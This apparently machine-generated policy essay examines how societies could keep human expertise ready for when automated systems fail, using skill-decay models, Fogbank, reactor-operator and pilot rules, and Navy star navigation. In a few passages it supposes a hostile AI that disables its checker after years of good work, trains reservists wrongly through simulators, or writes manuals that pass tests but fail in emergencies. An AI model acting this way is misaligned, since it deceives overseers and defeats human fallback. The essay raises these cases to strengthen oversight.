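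The extra 37% is necessary only if nothing else replaces the lost skill. If people already in training add 0.1 each period, a reserve that starts at 1 stays at 1. The requirement also shrinks if the emergency work keeps people in practice, as it probably would for surgeons operating every day. The formula better suits people whose skill keeps fading during the failure, or a reserve that loses members faster than it can replace them.

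A firm trying to minimise its average costs gives little weight to a rare failure. A regulator could create the need, N, by setting a floor, for example by requiring staff to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. For an organisation that bears all the harm, this requirement adds nothing to costs with the weak or medium checker and about 15% with the strong one.

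A regulator can set a floor on human expertise without estimating the chance of a failure, which a country could take centuries to learn from experience. A floor also gives some protection against a hostile machine, which could wait until the checker had worked perfectly for years, then disable it to slip errors past people. The organisation with the strong checker would then miss 78.5% of errors, compared with its long-run average of 8.8%. Because a floor applies at all times, the machine would gain nothing by waiting. However, the floor covers only the kinds of error the regulator has thought to specify.

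Firms have cheaper ways to meet a floor than training more people. During a breakdown, if the organisation with the strong checker accepts false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, it catches 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, with no extra skill. This would work for software updates, most of which can wait. It would not work for a grid controller, who cannot delay a fifth of her decisions, or for a surgeon treating a burst appendix.

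### Better machines and costlier practice

*Managing the Human Fallback*, by Simrita Singh, Naireet Ghosh and Tinglong Dai, considers a case closer to full automation, in which workers are worse at the job than the AI. Involving them lowers output whenever the AI is working. A firm with no competitors for its workers would involve them only because they may have to take over later if the AI fails.

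This firm's decision depends on how reliable the AI is, not on how capable it is. If the chance that the AI fails drops from 20% to 1%, the firm expects to use its workers' unaided skill one-twentieth as often, so the skill is worth far less to it.

Meanwhile, keeping the skill takes more work. Let h be the share of cases in which workers stay actively involved, p the AI's failure rate, f the rate at which people learn and g the rate at which they forget. In this model people learn from the failures they have to deal with, so learning is proportional to f × p × h. They forget when they leave the work to the AI, in proportion to g × (1 − h). Skill holds steady when the two are equal, which gives

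h = g / (fp + g).

With f = 1 and g = 0.1, the results are:

| AI failure rate | Share of cases people must work on | Failures per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 200 |
| 10% | 50% | 100 |
| 5% | 67% | 50 |
| 1% | 91% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 1 |

An employer with a very reliable machine would have to keep people involved in nearly all of the machine's work to prepare them for failures that almost never happen, and few employers would pay for that.

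Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, put rough values for several occupations into the formula. Software developers would have to work on 75% of cases to keep their skill, and radiologists, whose AI he assumes fails less often, on 92%. Raising or lowering the radiologists' rate of forgetting by half moves their figure only between 85% and 94%. But Bauer based that rate partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, and he notes that other researchers dispute whether AI caused the decline it found.

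The formula is much more sensitive to how people learn. If checking a correct AI answer teaches radiologists half as much as dealing with a failure, Bauer calculates that their share falls from 92% to 67%. If people learn equally well from every case in which the AI works, Singh and colleagues' more general formula gives h = g / (f + g), regardless of how reliable the AI is. In the example above, h is 9%.

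Bauer thinks that people learn little from checking. He cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers of mammograms were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. This is strong evidence that they deferred to the AI, but the experiment did not measure what they learned. Bauer says that how much people learn from checking is the most valuable number for researchers to estimate.

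Employers could also make up for the lack of AI failures by switching the AI off on purpose. In the formula, learning depends on how often people have to manage without the AI, whatever the reason. If a hospital switched its AI off for a fifth of its cases, its surgeons would learn as if p were at least 20%, and involving them in about a third of cases would be enough. This scheduled practice would cost much less than involving surgeons in 91% of cases, but the hospital would lose the AI's better results whenever it was off.

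### A predicted collapse of skill

The sudden collapse predicted in *The enrichment paradox*, by Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, comes from a model with two equations. The first adds forgetting to the learning formula given earlier, and describes how human ability, H, changes over time:

dH/dt = a(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD.

D is the share of work people delegate to AI, a is the learning rate, b is the forgetting rate, and ε is a small constant that lets people begin learning again from nothing.

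The second equation describes how delegation changes:

dD/dt = cD(1 − D)(K − H) + sD²(1 − D).

K is the AI's ability, H is human ability, c is how strongly people respond to a better machine, and s is social pressure to do as others do. If K is greater than H, people delegate more and lose ability, which widens the gap and leads them to delegate still more.

In simulations of 100 people with some random variation, average ability stays above 0.80 as long as K is below 0.80. It falls to 0.594 when K is 0.85, 0.162 when K is 0.90 and 0.045 when K is 0.95. Under other assumptions, the steepest part of the fall comes at a K somewhere from 0.82 to 0.92. The collapse near 0.85 appears only when random events in the simulation push people from one of the model's two stable states to the other. The equations alone don't produce it, because both states exist for every K below 1.

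The simulation results for the 20% practice rule are less encouraging than Park and colleagues suggest. With K at 0.9, the rule nearly doubles ability, from 0.159 to 0.305, but that is still less than a third of full ability and well below 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience. A 40% rule, or two days of practice every working week, raises ability to 0.528.

There is little evidence for the parts of the model that matter most. Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates from studies of students, colonoscopy, satellite navigation and pilots. They fitted each rate to a single observed decline, which a model with a free rate can always match. They also compared the first equation with mathematics scores from PISA, an international school test, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The equation used three parameters and accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

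That test used internet adoption in place of D, so it did not involve the second equation. K appears only in that equation, so even a perfect fit would not support a threshold. Internet use also rose alongside many other changes in schools. The average score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 28 points over the period, 17 of them between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues acknowledge that PISA cannot show what caused the decline, and that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis".

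Their warning about recovery also seems overstated. They estimate that relearning a lost ability takes roughly 1/(aε), and say that a society might need centuries to undo a decade of delegation. But in their equation, people learn faster as they regain ability. If everyone stops using AI (D = 0) and ε is 0.01, the equation's exact solution shows that people starting from nothing reach half of full ability after about 4.6/a, not 100/a. The paper's sensitivity test fits this result better, since cutting ε from 0.25 to 0.01 multiplies recovery time by only 2.8. The number of years still depends on a, which nobody has measured for a society that has lost a skill completely.

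The model captures a plausible way for skill to spiral downward, and it gives a government a reason to pay for practice early. But the government can't use it to determine at what level of AI ability to start or how much practice to require. GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023 on the paper's measure, which compares AI and human exam scores.

### Whether workers or customers would pay

Singh and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1962 that a competitive firm will not pay for skills its workers can take elsewhere. Once trained, the workers can demand a wage that matches their new value, so the firm gets nothing back. Workers therefore sometimes pay for the training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn, and earn the money back later.

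Firms can also take advantage of one another's training. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, two identical firms hire from the same pool of workers. The first involves its workers fully, which builds their skill. The second leaves everything to the AI and benefits when some of the first firm's workers move to it. The second firm earns 7.732 per worker, about 4% more than the first firm's 7.465.

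Competition for workers can have the opposite effect. If firms all pay similar wages, they may attract good people by offering jobs that build skill. In the model, this mainly helps workers who are already almost as good as the AI, because their added skill is worth the most to other employers.

Full automation would remove both reasons for private spending on training. In Becker's account, trainees accept low pay because they expect higher wages later, but no employer would pay higher wages for skills that machines supply more cheaply. Firms would not compete for skilled workers either. A few people would still learn surgery out of interest, as some learn to make barrels today, but a country could not count on having enough of them.

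Customers might pay more to a firm that has kept its human skill, if they could tell which firms had. AI makes this difficult, because a firm with no competent staff can produce equally polished work. Bauer describes a study of an online labour market where, once language models could write applications, the quality of an application stopped predicting whether the applicant would complete the job.

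A promise to pay compensation could be a better signal. A hospital whose surgeons can take over from a failed robot will seldom have to pay, so it can promise a large sum at little expected cost, while the same promise would be expensive for a hospital without such surgeons. Bauer finds that such a promise can distinguish competent providers from others only under certain laws and contracts. Customers must be able to prove fault and afford to sue, and the provider must be able to pay and bear the loss itself.

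Pooled insurance removes the signal, because a hospital that shares its losses with every other hospital pays the same however skilled its surgeons are. Bauer therefore finds no useful signal in Britain's National Health Service. *Insuring the Fallback* reached a similar conclusion about liability cover. Bauer's calculations also show no useful signal in American business contracts, but he warns that his comparisons between countries depend on the assumptions. He runs a compliance consultancy and has published a book that draws on this work, so he has some commercial interest in the subject.

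Even a well-designed promise of compensation would be a poor guide to whether a firm is ready for every machine to fail at once. In such a collapse, most firms would be bankrupt and customers would have nobody to sue, so an incompetent firm could make the promise with as little risk as a competent one.

### Learning that benefits other people

People who learn something often help others who did none of the work. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. She studies it for the patient's sake and ignores the wider benefit. If AI tells her how to treat the patient, she has less reason to study the case, and if she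 doesn't, other doctors lose what she would have added.

If X measures how accurate a community's general knowledge is, its next value is given by

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + s,

where E is what people's learning adds and s is how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. Suppose X is 1 and s is 0.2. If people add 0.25 each period, X stays at 1. If they add half as much, X falls to about 0.92. Case knowledge is less useful without general knowledge, so people then have even less reason to learn.

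Whether knowledge then collapses depends on how strongly people respond to rewards. Let r be the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for learning falls by 1%. When general knowledge X is close to zero, keeping it from shrinking further takes effort proportional to X², while people choose effort proportional to X^(r/2). If r is above 4, people's effort falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks, and a community whose knowledge drops below a tipping point eventually loses all of it. If AI is accurate enough, every community eventually loses all its general knowledge. If r is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but a community with any left can recover to a stable level.

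An r of 4 means that effort responds very strongly to reward. If the reward for learning halved, people with an r of 4 would cut their effort by about 94%, while those with an r of 1 would cut it by half. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a July 2026 critique, points out that nobody has measured this response. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves note that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less responsive, so a rule that keeps doctors studying could prevent a collapse.

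*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension of their model where AI generates some knowledge without human help, so knowledge no longer falls to zero in a collapse. Under full automation, machines would do the research, so general knowledge might grow rapidly while fewer people understood it. The concern about collapse would then apply to what people know, which matters if they ever have to manage without the machines.

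Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects instead that each generation in the model is identical and disappears after one period, so nobody old is around to teach the young. She argues that overlapping generations would change the results about stability. Older experts could slow a collapse, but they could not prevent one indefinitely unless some of the young learned enough to become teachers.

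Some evidence supports the first step in the model. The July critique cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Programmers who ask an AI system instead may get a better answer, but nobody else can read it. The decline does not show that programmers as a group know less.

In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people are best off with AI of intermediate accuracy. A summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a two-stage policy: a temporary moratorium on AI agents while people rebuild their shared knowledge, then a permanent cap on the agents' accuracy. Such a cap would be very hard to defend in medicine, where less accurate advice would harm patients. Better sharing of what people learn is a more attractive remedy, because in the model it always makes them better off. A government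 could pay experts to teach and publish their methods without limiting the accuracy of AI.

### What a government could buy

A government could make firms pay for more of the harm they cause, require them to keep a minimum level of skill, or subsidise practice. A firm can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so full liability would do little in the case of the insulin company. A minimum standard does not depend on the firm's wealth, but it costs money. In Gan and Gan's illustration, requiring an organisation with the strong checker to catch half of all errors during breakdowns costs it 0.106 per period if it bears all the harm and 0.190 if it bears 30%. An organisation that bears only 30% gains less from the errors it prevents, so it would need a larger subsidy to comply willingly.

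A subsidy would work better if it paid for results rather than hours of training. The government could measure results by testing how well teams find planted errors with the AI off. A test with 100 flawed cases and 100 sound ones could distinguish a team that catches half of the errors from one that catches 90%. It could not reliably detect a team's loss of skill over a single period, so the government would need larger tests or several years of results to notice a slow decline.

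Under full automation the government would probably have to pay the whole cost. The 4,000 doctors in the earlier example would cost the imaginary country 0.2% of its output, which it could easily afford. Persuading voters would be harder, because they would see the expense every year and might never see the benefit. A finance minister who cut the reserve would probably have left office before anyone needed it.

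Countries could also rely on each other's experts without paying for their own, as the two firms do. If a neighbour keeps a crew that can make insulin by hand, a government may decide to save $500 million a year by having no crew and importing insulin in an emergency. But the neighbour may be planning to do the same, and then neither would have a crew. An agreement to share the cost could solve this if each country trusted the other to export insulin even during a shortage at home.

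## Whether expertise can be kept ready or rebuilt

A government willing to pay for a reserve of experts would also need to know how to keep them competent and whether it could recover a lost skill. No country has prepared people for the failure of a fully automated economy, but nuclear regulators, airlines, weapons laboratories and the US Navy have each kept people ready for rare events or tried to recover a skill they had lost.

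### Practice floors for reactor operators and pilots

The US Code of Federal Regulations requires nuclear power reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to stay active. That is about a ninth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to normal duties.

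Operators must also pass an operating test every year and a written examination during a training programme that lasts no more than two years. Each year they practise starting up and shutting down the reactor and handling emergencies such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. Over two years they also cover other faults, including broken instruments and malfunctioning automatic controls.

With a minimum this low, one workplace could keep many people in practice. A control-room post staffed around the clock provides 273 eight-hour shifts in a quarter of about 91 days, enough for 39 operators to work seven each. The imaginary country of ten million people could therefore keep all 1,000 of its reserve grid workers and insulin makers in practice with 26 such posts, divided between a small insulin factory and a human-run district of the grid. This assumes that seven shifts are enough. The regulation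 includes no estimate of how an operator's skill would differ with five shifts or twenty.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule requires less. An airline may not use a pilot who hasn't made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days, but the pilot can do all three in an approved simulator. Pilots who miss the deadline must make three more under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The rule doesn't specify how much of this they must fly by hand.

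A pilot can therefore meet the minimum requirement while getting little practice at flying without automation. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, drew on visits to nine randomly selected US airlines. It concluded that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but said no industry-wide analysis had confirmed this.

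Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these told its pilots to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, though its managers said the pilots rarely, if ever, flew there.

Official tests could miss the problem too. A pilot who tested others for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake. The FAA replied that it had always required training and testing in manual flying, and that a new rule would add hand-flown arrivals and departures by 2019. The auditors objected that the FAA had not explained how it knew this would be enough.

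A reserve could repeat this mistake. If its surgeons each logged 100 operations a year with a robot guiding every cut, they would meet a high quota but learn little about operating without the robot. The reserve would have to record what they did unaided and test them with the robots switched off. The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out, it requires the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be competent, but doesn't specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

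### How the United States lost and remade Fogbank

Fogbank is a material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by US submarines. The government made it in the 1980s, stopped production in the 1990s and later dismantled the factory, leaving only a small pilot plant. In 2000 it began a programme to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank. By then, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

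The agency saw the danger and made a sensible plan to open a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, and to practise at the pilot plant in the meantime. It also considered an alternative material that was cheaper and easier to make, but abandoned it, partly because the agency had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

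The new factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. It was the site's first new factory in 30 years, so the people building it had little recent experience either, and the contractor underestimated how long training and certifying staff would take. Work at the pilot plant had stopped in 2003 because the agency moved the money elsewhere, and it resumed on a smaller scale than planned. In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The agency completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

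These problems cost $69 million. The agency spent $22 million fixing production and $23 million developing an alternative material after all. The other $24 million kept the plant that assembles the warheads on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the auditors had found terrible management, not a lack of expertise. But the management failures were so costly because the NNSA had to relearn how to make Fogbank. In answers the Center published, the NNSA said that retirements had made it harder to restart production from scratch. It also said that it had solved all the problems, with help from other nuclear sites and private companies, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original.

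Fogbank is a hopeful example as well as a warning, because the United States recovered the lost skill of making it in about eight years. But it did so with thousands of working scientists and engineers in related fields, whom a fully automated economy would not have.

### Weapons scientists without weapons tests

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, so its weapons scientists cannot get the most realistic kind of practice and work on the existing stockpile instead. In January 1996 the Department of Energy began a programme to extend the weapons' lives by 20 to 30 years and to certify, without underground tests, that they would still perform as required. Three design laboratories and four production sites replace ageing parts and use experiments and computer models to check the new ones. The National Nuclear Security Administration estimated that the programme cost about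 $2.1 billion from fiscal year 2003 to 2008.

The scientists therefore practise on real warheads, although they never see one explode. Their computer models have also improved. Early in the Fogbank programme, the models could not show conclusively that the alternative material would behave the same way, but by 2007 the laboratories were more confident in such an analysis.

The programme's early results were mixed. It finished refurbishing its first warhead, the W87, in 2005, about two years late and more than $300 million over budget. It finished refurbishing the B61 bomb on schedule in 2008, but the refurbished bombs did not meet all of the programme's objectives, and each cost almost twice as much as planned. GAO blamed poor management and oversight, so the overruns are not good evidence that the scientists had lost their skill. But designing a new weapon is a different job from refurbishing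 an old one, so successful refurbishment would not prove that they could do it.

An expert reserve would have a similar problem, because a country cannot switch off all its machines to find out whether its reservists would cope. It would have to judge their readiness from partial tests, such as running one district without machines for a week.

The weapons complex also shows how expensive working equipment can be. In 2025 GAO reported that a new uranium-processing plant would cost $10.35 billion and reach full operation eight years late, partly because of a shortage of workers. Until 2034, staff will have to keep using a building from 1945, and operating it safely until 2035 will cost about $463 million. In 2026 GAO counted 28 major construction projects across the complex, estimated to cost more than $30 billion in total. Most of this spending would be needed just to keep making weapons,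 so it isn't the price of preserving expertise. But experts need somewhere to work, and a factory kept for a reserve of experts would eventually need replacing.

### The Navy's return to the stars

The US Naval Academy taught students to navigate by the sun and stars for more than a century. Then satellites made it possible to find a ship's position to within feet. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that the academy stopped teaching the method in 1998, while an official Navy account gives the date as 2006. In 2000 the Navy began replacing sextants and paper charts with computers, and in 2006 it ended star navigation training across the fleet.

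The Navy wanted the time to teach officers to use its complex electronic system. Its head of training told Michigan Public (2016) that "we don't have infinite training time available". The armed forces already had some warning of the electronic system's risks. According to Lawfare's *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats*, an unannounced military exercise in 1997 had exposed serious weaknesses in computer security.

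The US Navy resumed training ships' navigators in celestial navigation in 2011, and the Naval Academy began teaching it again in the summer of 2015. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson 2015), the Navy's account, gives hacking as one reason, but adds that electrical failures and faulty satellites could also cause a navigation failure. The academy added three hours of celestial navigation to an existing course, with homework and tests. Nearly 600 students also encountered it at sea each summer. The academy's sailing team used it in a race to Bermuda, relying on satellites only for the first 50 miles.

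Three hours is enough to explain the method but probably not enough to make anyone good at it. But the Navy's change shows that an organisation can restart a lapsed skill with little effort while people who know it are still around. An instructor told Military Times (2015) that the Navy had not taught star navigation for about ten years, so new lieutenants had never learned it. Officers who had learned it before 1998 could still be serving, since a 1997 graduate would have served for only 18 years by 2015. Textbooks were still in print, and a company near the academy still sold sextants. If the Navy had waited until the 2030s, hardly any of those officers would still have been serving.

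### A company that removed its automation

Companies sometimes stop using automation, which shows what their staff can still do without it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees. For over a decade, the firm had used specialised software to account for its fixed assets, such as equipment, and to calculate how much value they lost each year. In 2015 it switched to a general accounting system that left these calculations to its accountants, who typically did them in a spreadsheet.

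The accountants had lost some of their expertise and had to relearn complicated procedures. They thought mistakes were likely, and mistakes in tax reporting can have legal consequences. As long as the software worked, neither they nor their managers had an obvious way to notice the loss.

The study is small, with 18 interviews of 16 people, and only two of the people who raised the problem in the first round worked directly on fixed assets. The researchers began interviewing after the switch, so they had no earlier tests for comparison. A later Aalto University article on the team's 2023 follow-up paper says employees "could no longer perform core accounting tasks", but the 2018 study supports only a partial loss of expertise.

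In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen considers the loss of skills harmful when workers remain responsible for tasks they no longer understand well enough to take over.

### What survived in each case

People rebuilt all three lapsed skills from something that remained:

| Lost skill | How it lapsed | What remained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making Fogbank | Production stopped in the 1990s | A pilot plant, a few records and experts in related work | About eight years |
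| Star navigation | The fleet stopped all training in 2006 | Older officers, textbooks and sextants | Training restarted after five years for ships' navigators |
| Fixed-asset accounting | Software did the work for over a decade | Accountants with general training | Staff had to relearn the work |

Full automation could eventually remove nearly everything in the third column. A country would need to preserve only part of it, and could do so by keeping a small working plant for each essential product, a few teachers for each profession and good records. It would also need newcomers, who would no longer arrive through ordinary junior jobs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this the "Missing Junior Loop" and warns that expertise will decline unless someone deliberately supports practice.

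Records can help newcomers more if they include failures. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain that scientists rarely write down which published procedures need adjusting or which approaches several teams have quietly abandoned. They describe a 2016 study in which researchers trained a computer model partly on unpublished failed experiments. The model chose conditions for making new compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did. A reserve's insulin makers could record every spoiled batch and what they think caused it.

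Even good records would leave out tacit knowledge, so a new insulin maker would still need to work beside an experienced one.

### Simulators in place of real work

Simulators let trainees practice without endangering real patients or causing a blackout on a real power grid. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes that governments fund "flight simulators for work" in which experts face artificial emergencies, so that society can still check its machines independently in a crisis.

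Simulators are most useful for rare events. If a complication occurs in one operation in 500, a reserve surgeon who operates 100 times a year will see it about once every five years, but she could rehearse it every month on a simulator. Reactor operators rehearse a loss of coolant on simulators for the same reason. Simulators can also teach routine skills well. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites research in which simulation with carefully designed practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific medical skills.

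Simulator training may make people good at the simulator but not at the job. The inspector general's audit describes a 2013 NASA study that gave pilots emergencies both in the predictable form common in airline training and in a less predictable form closer to a real flight. The study concluded that training might not carry over well to real flights. Instructors can vary the timing and order of faults, but, as Bainbridge pointed out, they can't simulate faults they don't know about. Real patients also arrive with combinations of problems that no instructor would have chosen.

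Under full automation, machines would probably build and update the simulators. Any error in their model of the grid could carry over into the simulator, and a hostile system could train reservists to respond incorrectly. Some experts would have to check the simulator against real equipment from time to time.

The rules for reactor operators are a good model because they combine ordinary shifts at the plant with simulated emergencies. A reserve surgeon could do low-risk operations on volunteers and rehearse dangerous complications on a simulator. Newcomers would probably need a larger share of real work than veterans, who can compare a simulated patient with the many real ones they remember.

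### When machines outgrow human expertise

The hardest objection to a reserve is that machines may replace the methods its experts know, and more practice at those methods would not solve this. A grid designed by machines might have no control room and depend on equipment no engineer has studied, so a controller who could run the grid of 2026 perfectly might not know how to start operating it.

Under current rules, even small differences between systems can mean that an expert needs retraining. A US reactor operator's licence covers only one facility, and a pilot's recent landings count towards recent-experience requirements only if they were made in the type of aircraft the pilot will fly. People designed these reactors and aircraft, yet regulators do not assume that someone who can run one can run another. Operators must also keep up with changes to their own plant. If machines redesigned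 a plant every six months, it would change four times during a two-year training programme.

A well-funded reserve could even be dangerous if the public saw its members run old equipment expertly and assumed they could run the new equipment too.

Some skills would be much less affected than others. Machines may redesign the power grid completely, but a burst appendix will probably be much the same in 2100 as it is now. A surgeon with today's training could still remove one if she had instruments, light and anaesthetic. She would have more trouble with patients who had unfamiliar implants or depended on drugs that only machines could make. For power, water and industry, defenders of a reserve have three main replies.

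### Keep systems that people can run

The simplest reply is to keep some equipment that people understand, such as the old insulin factory with manual valves. It would need regular use, its own supply of spare parts and complete separation from the machine-run system.

Such equipment could be much smaller than the system it backs up. A simple grid that carried a tenth of the country's normal electricity could not supply every home, but it might keep hospitals, waterworks and cold stores running. Engineers would have to build the connections to those places in advance and be able to disconnect everyone else.

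This need not force people to preserve old routines for their own sake. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026), a paper on education and human ability, addresses a similar concern. It argues that the important test is whether those responsible can explain a choice, answer a challenge to it and repair the practice if delegating it to a machine proves harmful. By that standard, the country could replace its manual valves with something better as long as a human crew could still operate and repair the replacement.

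The country could also redesign the system so that it needs fewer difficult skills. If the NNSA had developed its easier alternative to Fogbank in 2000, it might not have depended so heavily on what its retired staff had known. A reserve could similarly choose an older drug that is easy to make over a better one that is hard to make. Patients would be more likely to get treatment in an emergency, though the treatment would be worse.

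### Require documentation that people can follow

A government could instead allow complex systems only if machines documented them in a form people could use. The documents would have to explain how to run, repair and shut down the equipment, and why its designers had made their main choices. Regulators could test the documents by asking a team of engineers who had never seen the system to restart it with no other help.

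Machines might be very good at preserving expertise in manuals. They could write a manual for every level of expertise, answer questions about it and revise any page that confused a reader. They could also record every failed design, which human scientists seldom do. A reserve's engineers would then have to learn only enough to use the manuals, which is far easier than learning to design the systems the manuals describe.

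The requirement would slow the machines down, though, and might rule out their best designs. If no clear explanation of a design existed, the government would have to choose between a better system and one that people could repair. Competition would push it towards the better system, especially if rival countries had no such rule. Following the manuals might also require working sensors, special tools or parts that only other machines could supply.

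Documentation protects least against a hostile AI system, which could write instructions that work in every test but fail in a real emergency. A second AI system could check them, but it might share the first one's mistakes or aims. Skilled people would still have to try the instructions on real equipment, and they would need a place to practise.

### Aim for survival

A reserve could aim just to supply clean water, food, heat and basic medicine until someone repaired the machines or built something simpler. It would not need to keep the automated economy running. *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes measures that maintain critical functions during a shock, and Sienicki and Sienicki recommend preparing procedures for running essential services under degraded conditions.

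This lower aim answers much of the objection. In 2026 people could still produce all of these things with methods that human experts understood. If a reserve preserved those methods, it would not matter that machines had found better ones, because a backup does not have to perform as well as the system it replaces.

The methods would still need land, tools and raw materials. Suppose the imaginary country grew to fifteen million people and machines produced all its food in sealed buildings. If the remaining farmland and tools could feed only four million, a reserve of excellent farmers could not feed the other eleven million. The country would have to keep more land ready for farming, store years of food or rely on imports. Exercises in one town would not reveal this shortage, because the town could get supplies from outside. The Sienickis similarly warn that people can learn little from local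 tests about a collapse of civilisation unless they also know which resources would survive.

Being able to survive without the machines also falls short of the power over critical systems that *Position* asks for. People with that ability can disconnect the machines and survive. But if they can't understand or repair a system that starts stealing electricity or treating some patients unfairly, they can only put up with it or disconnect it and lose everything else it provides. Good documentation and a few experts who could follow it would at least let them try a repair first.
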